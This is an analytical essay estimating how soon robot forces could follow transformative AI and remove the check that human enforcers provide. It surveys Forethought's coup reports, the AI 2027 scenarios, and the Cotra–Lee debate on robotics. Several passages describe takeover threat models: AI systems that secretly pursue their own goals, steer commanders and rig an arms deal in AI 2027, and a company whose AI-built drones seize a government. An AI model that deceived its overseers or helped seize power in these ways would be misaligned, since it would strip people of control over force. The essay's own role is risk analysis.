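# How soon robotic coercion could follow transformative AI

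## Why rulers need human enforcers, and what the lag consists of

Robotic coercion is the use or threat of force against people by machines that need few or no human enforcers. Human enforcers are the police, soldiers and guards who make arrests, staff roadblocks, break up crowds and fight on a ruler's orders. Every government so far has depended on them, and they can refuse. If machines could do the same work, a ruler would no longer need the enforcers' consent. How soon that could happen depends on when AI matches people at intellectual work and on the lag between then and the date, presumably later, when there are enough machines, with suitable bodies and a place in a chain of command, to act as a police force or an army.

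### The check that enforcers provide

Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, points out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators need soldiers to provide military power, civil servants to carry out decisions, and a broad workforce to produce economic output. It treats people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders as one of history's main checks on power. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, goes further and holds that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even under a direct order. That is too hopeful as a general rule, since many soldiers and police have done so. Fisher argues more convincingly that an institution fails if its people leave, so the people who could leave hold the final power over it.

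Whether soldiers refuse orders usually depends on what they expect other soldiers to do. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, explained this in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want a bloodbath among themselves, so in a crisis each tries to end up on the winning side and watches the others to guess which side that is. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have already won, or they gather the top generals and declare that everyone in the room has agreed, expecting nobody to object. In Davidson's example, a tenth of the military can succeed in a coup even though the majority would rather keep the old government, provided that those in the majority do not know how many others share their view.

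Enforcers who stand aside therefore help a coup plotter but make a crackdown fail, because a ruler who faces a mass march needs people to close the roads and keep them closed.

Bangladesh in August 2024 is a well-documented case. Protesters had been demonstrating against Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina's government since July, and their leaders called a march on the capital, Dhaka, for 5 August. Some witnesses told the UN human rights office that on 3 August junior officers told the army chief they did not want to shoot protesters (OHCHR, *Human Rights Violations and Abuses related to the Protests*, 2025). *How Hasina government planned to thwart 'March to Dhaka' on 5 August*, an article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, reports what the UN investigators learned about the next two days. Late on 4 August, the prime minister and the security chiefs agreed that the army and the border guards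 would block the routes into central Dhaka with troops and armoured vehicles, by force if necessary, and that the police would "control mobs".

The next morning soldiers and border guards largely stood by. One senior official testified that the army had not deployed the forces it promised, and another testified that the border guards let 10,000 to 15,000 protesters an hour walk past entry points they were supposed to control. According to EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, the army chief had decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew, and had told the prime minister's office that the army could not keep the crowd from Hasina's residence. Hasina left for India by helicopter around 14:00, just before protesters stormed the building.

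The refusal was only partial. Police kept shooting people in many parts of the city that day, and a police commander later explained that the army had known since early morning that Hasina had fallen, but the police had not. OHCHR found that soldiers had also fired in some instances during the protests. Still, the army's restraint left the government unable to close the city, because the police could not do it alone. To make the army's choice irrelevant, a machine force would have had to hold the city's entry points against crowds of that size, which takes much more than flying a few armed drones over them.

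People in support roles can also withhold what a ruler needs. In October 2025, an army unit in Madagascar called CAPSAT sided with protesters, urged the security forces to refuse orders to shoot and claimed command of the whole military. President Andry Rajoelina reportedly fled. CAPSAT handles personnel, administration, logistics and technical services and is not a front-line combat unit, according to DW's *Madagascar* (2025). A robot force would similarly need technicians to charge, repair and update the machines, and as long as those technicians were people, the ruler would still depend on their consent.

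### AGI and the four stages of the lag

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. The definition doesn't require a body, so an AGI could draft an arrest warrant, plan a cordon and write a robot's software but have no way to physically seize anyone. Automated AI research is a narrower idea, in which AI systems do the work of the people who develop AI. It could come before AGI, since AI research is only one occupation among many, and it would probably bring AGI sooner.

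The lag is the time from AGI to a machine force large and capable enough that human enforcers can no longer stop an order by refusing it. Some writers, such as Forethought, start later, from AI that can already do physical as well as cognitive work, including controlling robots that fully replace soldiers. Forethought's scenarios of coups by robot armies therefore begin after most of the lag has passed, and they are not forecasts of what the first AGI would make possible.

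Four pieces of work fill the lag.

- **Control software.** A robot needs programs that turn camera images and other sensor readings into movement and judgement, good enough to climb a stairwell, tell a phone from a pistol and restrain someone without killing them. An AGI could write the code, but the robot's skills also depend on data about physical contact, which has to come from real machines or from simulation.
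- **Hardware.** The motors, joints, hands, batteries and sensors have to do the job for a whole shift, in the rain, with people throwing bricks.
- **Production.** Somebody has to build the fleet, and before that the factories, the machine tools and the supply of parts. If robots and automated factories came to build more of themselves, an industrial explosion, this stage could shrink a great deal.
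- **Fielding.** An army or police force has to buy the machines, maintain them, write rules for their use, connect them to a chain of command and trust them enough to send them out.

Fielding is the easiest part of the lag to overlook, because engineers don't control it. Forethought expects militaries to be cautious about full autonomy by default, but says that competition with a rival that is automating faster, a war or the threat of one, or a head of state who presses for quick deployment could overcome that caution. In one of its scenarios, officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers amid rising tension with a rival power. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. Even if such robots were fielded quickly, they would still check the ruler's power if they refused illegal orders, but that check would depend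 on the machines rather than on human soldiers.

Much of this work can overlap. Engineers can train control software on prototypes while others improve the hardware, and some of that training will carry over to the next model. The software can even be finished after the robots leave the factory, because owners can install it later. Hardware flaws are harder to fix. If a badly designed knee joint cracks after a month, the maker has to open up every unit to replace it. Mass production therefore has to wait until the design is mostly settled, although a manufacturer willing to take the risk can put up the buildings and order the machine tools beforehand. Robots can't be fielded in large numbers until they are mass-produced, but the legal changes, repair depots and small-batch trials can come earlier.

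The lag is therefore shorter than the sum of its stages. Leaving early gambles aside, it is roughly the longer of the software and hardware stages, plus production, plus whatever part of fielding cannot start until the robots exist. In an invented example, software takes two years, hardware four, production three and fielding two, one of which could run early. The stages add up to eleven years, but the overlaps reduce the lag to eight. If AI halved the software stage, the lag would still be eight years, because hardware would still take four. If hardware instead took one year, the lag would fall to six, and the two-year software stage would become the limiting one.

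The lag includes only the work that remains when AGI arrives. For any task an existing drone can do, the hardware stage is already complete.

### How slow steps limit a speed-up

The same logic applies inside each stage. Suppose a development programme takes one unit of time, and AI can accelerate a share p of it by a factor s. The rest, 1 − p, takes as long as before, and the accelerated share now takes p/s. The new total is the sum of the two, and the overall speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

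overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it can be split across many processors. With s = 50 and p = 0.8, the new time is 0.2 + 0.016 = 0.216, so the programme runs about 4.6 times as fast. With p = 0.5, the new time is 0.51, so it runs about twice as fast.

| Share AI can accelerate (p) | s = 10 | s = 50 | s without limit |
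|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 |

With s = 50, a hardware programme that would have taken ten years takes a little over two if p = 0.8, and a little over five if p = 0.5. Beyond a certain point, smarter AI hardly shortens the programme. At p = 0.8, raising s from 50 to infinity increases the overall speedup only from 4.6 to 5, whereas raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 at s = 50 nearly doubles it, to 8.5. Much of the disagreement about the lag comes from different estimates of p.

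Here p is a share of calendar time, which can differ a lot from the share of effort or money. An endurance test may need only one technician but take six months. Engineers might shrink p by replacing some bench tests with simulation, or by running fifty prototypes side by side instead of one after another. The formula takes the list of steps as given, but a capable enough AI might change which steps are needed.

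AI research already offers an example of fast workers held back by slower inputs. In November 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had progressed about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated from that doubling how much faster the researchers must be working. A model's abilities depend on better algorithms and on computing power for training, so if only the algorithms sped up, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If those two matter about equally, the labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the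 higher pace, which raises the estimate to around ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.

An s of 10 and an overall speed-up of 2 correspond, in the bottleneck formula, to a p of about 0.56. The match is loose because extra labour in Cotra's model can always make up for some of the missing computing power, so there is no hard ceiling on the speed-up. AI research is close to pure cognitive work, and its experiments run on computers, yet making its researchers ten times faster only doubles the overall pace. Anyone who expects AI to make battery development ten times faster has to explain why furnaces and test rigs would hold researchers back less than limited computing power does.

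### When AGI might arrive

Forecasts of the starting date have moved a long way during 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its member Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. A much larger shift came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is a strong form of automated AI research. It means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will pass a higher bar than AGI before 2028, by being better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar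 work.

Their biggest piece of evidence was the METR report. Several simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid 2027 and mid 2028, and the group's own model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. That model deserves some suspicion because, less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had assigned a probability of under 4% to as much AI-driven acceleration as METR's findings implied for November. Lifland and colleagues call their explanation of what went wrong highly preliminary.

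Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, reports far more cautious forecasts. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, gave 2047.

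Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from how the questions are defined, since the survey requires a commercially available system and a panel majority that recognises it. Most of the gap is real disagreement, and recent progress favours the earlier dates. The survey's experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success; METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, while AI experts underestimated it less. The panel also answered half a year before METR's findings came out. AGI before 2030 now looks more likely than the survey's medians suggest, though nobody has tested these forecasters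 on the last stretch to AGI.

An earlier AGI date moves the whole sequence forward but does not shorten the lag. If AGI arrives in 2028 and the lag is twelve years, a machine force could replace human enforcers in 2040. If AGI arrives in 2040 and the lag is only three years, that could happen in 2043. An earlier AGI date may even lengthen the lag, because robot makers are already improving their machines and will have finished less of that work when AGI arrives. METR's evidence is about how fast one company improves its models. It applies to joints, batteries and factories only to the extent that better models can speed up work on them, which depends on p.

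## The view that robot forces would follow AGI within a few years

Some writers expect robot forces to follow AGI within a few years, because they think AI could speed up most of the physical work as well as the thinking. Their argument has five steps. AI takes over AI research and improves rapidly, in an intelligence explosion. Millions of AI researchers then turn to robotics and weapons. Robots are still scarce, so AI directs human workers to build new factories. Robots from those factories replace the workers and build more robots. Meanwhile, military rivalry pushes governments to deploy the machines. All five steps would have to go quickly for this timeline to hold, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

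### From automated AI research to robotics

The best evidence is for the automation of AI research. Using METR's findings, Lifland and colleagues estimated that by November 2026 AI was speeding up AI progress to about 1.7 times its historical pace, five months ahead of the schedule in "AI 2027". Other forecasters have changed their forecasts too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. It also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best people at every kind of thinking, by 2030. Many others remain sceptical.

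A faster pace today does not guarantee an intelligence explosion later, since AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Scott Alexander, a co-author of "AI 2027", answers this objection in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. The team asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go if they had many AI helpers but no extra computing power, and most answered "somewhat faster". The team expects such gains to compound, because each improved AI helps to build the next, and estimates that the run-up to superintelligence would take about a year. That estimate relies heavily on guesses by people who have never had such helpers, but the team has argued for it, and METR's later findings are consistent with it.

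Forethought's report on coups bases its account of the move into robotics and weapons on a simple calculation. If AI needed no more computation than a human brain to do the same work, AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030, each working around the clock. A single AI project could then put more thinking into military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade.

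The number of AI researchers is plausible, but their effect on hardware is largely an assumption. A decade's worth of thinking produces a decade's worth of progress on joints and batteries only if testing also speeds up. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar partly concede this in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), where they write that some technologies might not speed up until the industrial explosion has begun, because researchers would lack the physical equipment to run enough experiments.

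### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar avoid much of this difficulty by starting with human workers, who need no further development. They divide the industrial explosion into three stages.

In the first, AI-directed human labour, people still do the physical work while AI tells them how to do it. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI can follow what they are doing and advise them as they work. AI could also use the recordings to improve whole factories, and coordinate thousands of people on a complicated project. None of this requires better robots. Regulation could slow it down, and so could workers who dislike taking orders from AI.

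In the second stage, robot factories would be fully autonomous. A network of factories would make all the parts, tools and machines it needs without human workers, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoid because most equipment today is built for human bodies, but designers would later drop the human shape to gain efficiency.

The last stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines assemble a wide range of products. Davidson and Hadshar think the stock of these machines could eventually double in days or weeks, because small things, such as bacteria, can copy themselves faster than large ones. Only the first two stages matter for robotic coercion, since a robot police force would not need nanotechnology.

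Davidson and Hadshar themselves expect the industrial explosion to start later than the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly at first. They expect the later start because cognitive work is easier to automate. AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work, and it happens entirely on computers. Developers can also train AI on huge numbers of documents and perhaps screen recordings, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to collect.

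The industrial explosion would run more slowly partly because robots improve more slowly than AI. These two advocates estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to double in efficiency. Robots are also much harder to copy. Once a company has trained a powerful AI, it can run millions of copies straight away, but after someone perfects a humanoid robot, factories will need years to build millions of them. So even these advocates expect a gap of years between a working design and a large fleet.

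They estimate that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over. The figure comes from multiplying three gains:

- Individual workers become about twice as productive. Studies within firms find that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Better organisation brings another factor of three, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.
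- The manual workforce doubles as people who have lost office jobs switch to physical work.

Davidson and Hadshar multiply two, three and two to get twelve, which they round to about ten. They call the analysis a rough research note, and this part is particularly rough. A top firm may owe some of its lead to newer machines or a better location, which AI advice cannot supply. Doubling the number of workers does not double output if the existing workers already keep every machine busy. Factories could add night shifts, but they would still need more steel, parts and electricity. The tenfold figure is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for the first few years.

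A robot force could still come quickly without a tenfold gain. Robots would be a small part of industrial output at first, so a government that badly wanted a million of them could move workers and materials over from other industries. Until robots replaced those workers, the government would depend on them, and they could strike. But they would be a weaker check on the government than soldiers are, because they wouldn't be asked to shoot at a crowd and many would welcome the pay.

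### From remote work to robots

The change from human workers to robots is the weakest part of Davidson and Hadshar's case. They expect demand for physical labour to drive the development of robots that can fully replace people. When estimating robot growth, they assume that AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues for the assumption that an AGI could operate robots. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) reasons that an AGI would have to be able to do every remote job. Some of these jobs, such as mechanical engineering and animation, require spatial reasoning and a good sense of how objects move. To do every remote job, an AI would also need to control things in real time and keep learning. Binder concludes that an AI with all of those skills could also operate a robot.

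The argument is stronger than it first appears, because steering a machine over a video link is itself a remote job, so an AI that could do every remote job could do that one. But the first systems that people call AGI may not meet that standard. Lifland and colleagues' high odds for 2027 concern AI that can automate white-collar work, and such an AI could replace accountants, lawyers and programmers while still being bad at controlling a robot's gripper. There would then be a delay between AGI and AI that can control robots well, and Binder's argument does not show how long it would be.

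Binder's evidence on hardware comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls a machine from a distance. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. They have also used remotely controlled machines to build structures under water and to perform surgery. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years. Binder thinks these machines lacked a cheap operator. An ordinary industrial arm could not see or think, so engineers had to program each movement in advance at great cost, and a remote human operator made sense only where a person could not be present.

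AI has begun to control robots. Language models now operate robot arms and fly drones, and robots trained on recordings of human teleoperators can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

This is good evidence that existing hardware could do a lot of factory work, but weaker evidence that it could do police work. A surgical robot operates on a patient who lies still, in a room that staff have arranged around it. Factory owners can likewise redesign production around robots, and Binder expects them to, for instance by fixing a tool directly to a robot's arm so that it needs no fingers. Police cannot rearrange a stairwell before chasing someone up it, and the person they are chasing will not cooperate.

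The economic part of Binder's case is stronger. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces one worker at $30 an hour, day and night, would pay for itself in about six weeks. If it worked at half a person's speed for sixteen hours a day, it would take around four months, not counting electricity and repairs. Investors would have a strong reason to build such robots as fast as they could.

Binder's forecast is more moderate than the term "industrial explosion" suggests. It assumes no superintelligence or new technology. Investors would bid up the price of machine tools and construction labour, and factories might employ more people during the boom than before it. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, but robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. In a longer technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds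 little overall growth in the first two years after full automation, because only a small part of today's economy makes machinery and other capital goods.

Binder responds to doubts that robots could do everything by arguing that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of workers. That is a good reason not to worry much about the last few tasks in factories, but a ruler who needs people for one task in twenty still needs people who will obey. A force that used to employ 100,000 enforcers would need perhaps 5,000. They could refuse in principle, but the ruler could choose the most loyal and pay them extremely well, so partial automation would weaken this check on the ruler long before full automation removed it.

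### The timetable in "AI 2027"

The best-known account with dates is AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings. In the "race" ending, the United States and China keep competing, and a fictional American company, OpenBrain, stays slightly ahead. The scenario's AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, so the robots end up serving them rather than a human ruler, but the industrial timetable would matter just as much if the robots obeyed a president.

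| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| July 2027 | OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence arrives |
| During 2028 | Both countries set up special economic zones, where human workers build factories under AI direction |
| End of 2028 | Factories in the zones make a million new robots a month |
| 2029 | Both countries have large stocks of new weapons, including swarms of tiny drones that can poison infantry |
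| Late 2029 | People know that the machines could overpower them |

The lag from the AGI announcement is therefore a little over two years. In the special economic zones, governments waive most regulations. People who have lost their jobs move there for very high pay, and the AI instructs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. The AI has existing factories converted to make robots, which then help build better factories. Most of the new capacity is used to expand production further, and the rest goes to weapons and consumer goods.

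Alexander defends this speed with the example of Willow Run, a bomber plant that Ford built for the US government during the Second World War. Three years after the government's request, it was producing a bomber an hour. Ford had almost unlimited money and official support, good managers and an existing industrial organisation. Alexander thinks a superintelligence would have the same advantages. Investors would rush to fund it, governments would fear falling behind, and AI companies could buy factories. In 2025, OpenAI was already worth more than all US carmakers combined, excluding Tesla.

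"AI 2027" then supposes that a superintelligence could do in one year what people in the 1940s did in three. Alexander admits he is sceptical of this, but defers to colleagues who studied the question more closely. Another reason for doubt is that Ford was making a bomber that another company had already designed and flown, whereas the AI in the scenario has to design new robots and mass-produce them almost at once. Production would also start from a low base. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that the world made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A million robots a month would be 750 times that rate, although the scenario includes many kinds of robots and humanoids may be a minority.

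AI 2027 presents its dates as uncertain. It describes the period up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than what follows, and treats it as plausible that AI progress through 2027 could be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. A November 2025 note explains that 2027 was its authors' single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

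They have also checked and revised the AI dates several times. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had reached about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the step from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid 2029. By July they had raised that estimate to about 75%. That month the AI Futures Project also published *AI 2040*, a second scenario, in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments had not stepped in. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly. After METR's report in November, they moved the expected arrival of a superhuman AI researcher back to 2027.

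The scenario's dates for AI look more plausible now than they did at the start of 2026, but this adds little support for its dates for robots. Evidence that AI is improving faster does not show that factories could go from making small numbers of robots to making a million a month in about a year. For that, the scenario still relies on wartime precedents and on what its authors think a superintelligence could achieve.

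### Military rivalry

On this view, rivalry would give governments a reason to spend heavily and skip their usual precautions. In "AI 2027", OpenBrain's AI tells American commanders that China is building terrible new weapons. The commanders overcome their unease about removing people from decisions, and the Chinese AI makes the same case in Beijing. Alexander adds that if full automation let a rival's economy grow by 50% a year while a more cautious country's grew by 25%, the cautious country would fall dangerously behind if it waited much more than a year.

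In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson makes a similar point about military strength. He and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why an economy twice the size of a rival's could be worth 30 years of technological advantage, and why authoritarian governments might be better placed to win an industrial race. If authoritarian governments do have this advantage, they might be among the first able to build robot police that cannot refuse orders, and they would also gain the most from them.

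These writers argue convincingly that governments would want to move fast, but they mostly assume that armies and police forces could move that fast. An arms race would also favour weapons for fighting another state. The scenario's main examples are drones that kill infantry and interceptors that stop missiles, and neither can detain a protester or search a house. A ruler could still turn some of these weapons on civilians, but rivalry with a foreign power would not by itself produce a complete robot police force.

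Rivalry between governments does not always speed up a buildup. In "AI 2027", the two rival governments agree in 2029 to stop their arms buildup, although their AI systems have rigged the deal. In "AI 2040", governments negotiate severe limits on AI progress and robot production. AI Futures Project, which also wrote "AI 2027", recommends that plan but does not expect it to happen. It does, however, think an agreement on robots is at least possible.

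### A private force

A company might be able to skip military procurement. In one of Forethought's coup scenarios, a company's AI systems automate AI research, then other cognitive work and finally physical work, until the company has no human employees left. It takes in trillions of dollars in revenue and investment and builds huge numbers of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, its chief executive orders the robots to manufacture an army of tiny drones. The drones neutralise key military and government officials, and thousands more patrol the capital while the chief executive takes over as head of state.

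Nobody could build such a force unnoticed today, because it would take many people a long time and any of them could raise the alarm. If AI did both the design and the manufacturing, far fewer people would be involved. Forethought also describes a version in which a head of state or senior officer misuses procurement rules to build a personal guard.

Like Forethought's other scenarios, this one assumes capable robots already exist, but it shows how quickly the remaining steps might follow. The company could build its factories openly to make ordinary products, and would need secrecy only while it converted them to make weapons. It would also avoid the trials, contracts and legal reviews that slow an army down.

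The size of the force needed is harder to judge. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for successful coups when they could keep other troops from intervening, and killing or disabling a few hundred officials might take an even smaller force. But holding on to power could mean facing a crowd as large as the one that marched into Dhaka. Small armed drones could kill many people in such a crowd, and fear might keep others at home, but Forethought simply assumes that the drones could put down any opposition. If they could not, the chief executive would need robots that could close the roads and make arrests, and robots that can run a factory may not be able to do either.

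## The view that physical work would keep enforcement far behind software

Other writers doubt that robots will be able to run a factory without human help in the coming decades, let alone police a city. They mostly accept that AI will become very good at intellectual work, perhaps soon. But they think robots take a long time to design, make reliable and deploy widely, and that smarter software shortens this only a little. In the bottleneck formula, they think p is small.

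Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, defended this view against METR's Ajeya Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk.

### Forecasts of AI that needs no people

They debated when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra had defined this milestone in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. AI systems would be self-sufficient if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Their robots would have to keep the power stations running, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips and put up buildings to house them.

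Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach this point within ten years, and might do so within five. Lee thinks the chance of this happening within twenty years is under 10%. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Both forecasts count years from 2026 rather than from AGI. Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years but lacked the bodies. His median therefore implies that the physical work could take about another forty years.

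A robot police force is a much easier goal. A ruler who wants one can leave the mines, chip plants and power stations to human workers and can import parts. Lee is considering 100 million to a billion robots, but a few hundred thousand would outnumber the police of most countries. Policing is harder in one way, because suspects may fight back. Even so, Lee's figure of fifty years cannot serve as a forecast for robotic coercion. His individual arguments are more useful, since some of the obstacles he describes would delay police robots and others would not.

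### Hands and touch

Lee doubts that today's robots have good enough hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can make very precise movements. He says dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it is hard because the robot has to apply exactly the right force.

Cotra replies that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and that the important question is why those robots are not very useful. She suspects the problem is more their software than their hardware, as with self-driving cars. But she is unsure, and would like to know whether anyone could build a great robotic hand for $100 million. If so, robot makers would only have to bring the price down.

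Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who has built humanoids since the 1990s, and his companies include the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that robot makers are collecting the wrong kind of data. If he is right, better robot brains may not come quickly, because they depend on data.

He begins with how much people depend on touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In a demonstration at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches and took about four times as long, although she could still see the matches and feel the forces in her muscles.

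Brooks then argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers had already worked out how to capture the parts of the signal that matter to people. Telephone companies, for instance, had spent decades learning how far they could compress a voice before listeners stopped understanding it. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record, store, transmit and replay touch. Two leading humanoid makers, Figure and Tesla, train their robots largely on video of people using their hands, which contains no touch data. Teleoperation does only a little better, because operators feel hardly any force and can do little more with the robot's fingers than open and close them.

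Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Six months earlier, Scientific American reports, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had told journalists that humanoids were "a few-years-away problem". Both men have a commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips to robot makers, and Brooks's current company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investors' money.

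Even the data that robots can already record is scarce. The roboticist Ken Goldberg told The Robot Report that there is a "100,000-year data gap" between text and robot data, based on how long a person would take to read the text on the internet. The gap is less daunting than it sounds, because 100,000 robots running around the clock would record 100,000 years of experience in one year. But their operators would first have to find useful work for 100,000 clumsy robots, and if the robots had no sense of touch, their recordings would contain no touch data.

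Brooks makes a good case against training on video alone, but a weaker one against AI-controlled robots in general. When a reader suggested that infrared, ultrasound and other sensors could make up for missing touch, he answered that he was not arguing against such sensors. Language models are also an awkward precedent for him, because researchers had long expected that a machine would need experience of the world to use language well, and Brooks admits that the models' success surprised him.

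A reader of Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* made much the same point as Binder, adding that people learn to steer an unfamiliar teleoperated robot within hours. An AI that could do the same would avoid much of the data problem, but the robot's hands would still be weak and have little sense of touch. According to the magazine, an average man can lift 20 kilograms or more with each hand, while an advanced five-fingered robot hand can carry 4 kilograms. One recent robot hand has 17 touch sensors and another has 94.

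Developments in 2026 have not settled the question. In his January review of his predictions (quoted in New Savanna, 2026), Brooks was still confident that humanoid companies were collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing. He expected to be right for at least ten years. In July, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he kept to his forecast that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and hoped they would be by 2040. Researchers at Nvidia built ENPIRE, software that lets AI agents run their own experiments on physical robots. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, calls it a crude self-improvement loop. If such loops work at scale, robots could collect data on physical contact without human demonstrators, but only what their sensors can detect.

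A police robot would need good hands to handcuff someone who is struggling, but not to block a road.

### Breakdowns and repairs

Lee worries at least as much about durability. He says a human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days. He argues that a robot will never pay for itself if a motor in its elbow wears out within a week.

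Lee's favourite example is Starship, whose delivery robots are essentially boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour. He saw them working well at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company is much bigger, but its robots are still far from everywhere. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of repairs, human labour and thin profit margins. Brooks adds that each robot food delivery still involves at least three people, including the customer who takes out the food and a remote operator who steps in when something goes wrong.

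Cotra asks whether people should extrapolate robot production as they do solar panel and battery production, once everyone agrees that robot bodies are good enough and output is doubling every year. Lee grants that manufacturing costs would then fall predictably, but says repairs are a separate problem.

Cotra and Lee are closer on production than their forecasts suggest. If annual output doubled every year from the roughly 16,000 humanoids that Epoch AI estimates for 2025, the world would build its hundred-millionth in 2037, about twelve years later. Lee expects the step from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots to take ten to twenty years. They disagree mainly about whether that period has begun. Cotra suspects that today's bodies would be useful with better brains, whereas Lee thinks nobody has yet built a prototype with all the abilities that matter.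 The difference is smaller for a police force, because the total would pass 200,000 in 2028 at the same rate of doubling.

Lee also concedes that if AI needed only a thousand robot bodies, it could manage with ones that broke down every week, by constantly repairing or replacing them. This matters for coercion because a rich government could do the same on a larger scale. If each robot worked for a week and then spent a week in the workshop, the government would need 200,000 robots to keep 100,000 on duty. At Binder's price of $30,000 each, they would cost $6 billion, which many governments could afford.

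But the workshops would always hold 100,000 broken robots. If one technician could look after ten of them, the ruler would need 10,000 technicians to cooperate.

### The last one percent

Robots often learn to handle most situations long before they can handle nearly all of them. Lee recalls that ten years ago Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly, and people wrongly thought they could predict when it would reach 99.99%. He expects the same pattern across the economy, with companies using simple, sturdy machines for 95 to 99% of a job and hiring a person for the rest. That person has to be on site, so a mine in Chile would need a worker in Chile.

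Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining physical work. Language models learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time because their developers trained them on a wide range of text, and she thinks physical skills could follow the same pattern. A robot that met an unfamiliar task could consult textbooks, do the task badly at first and improve by trial and error.

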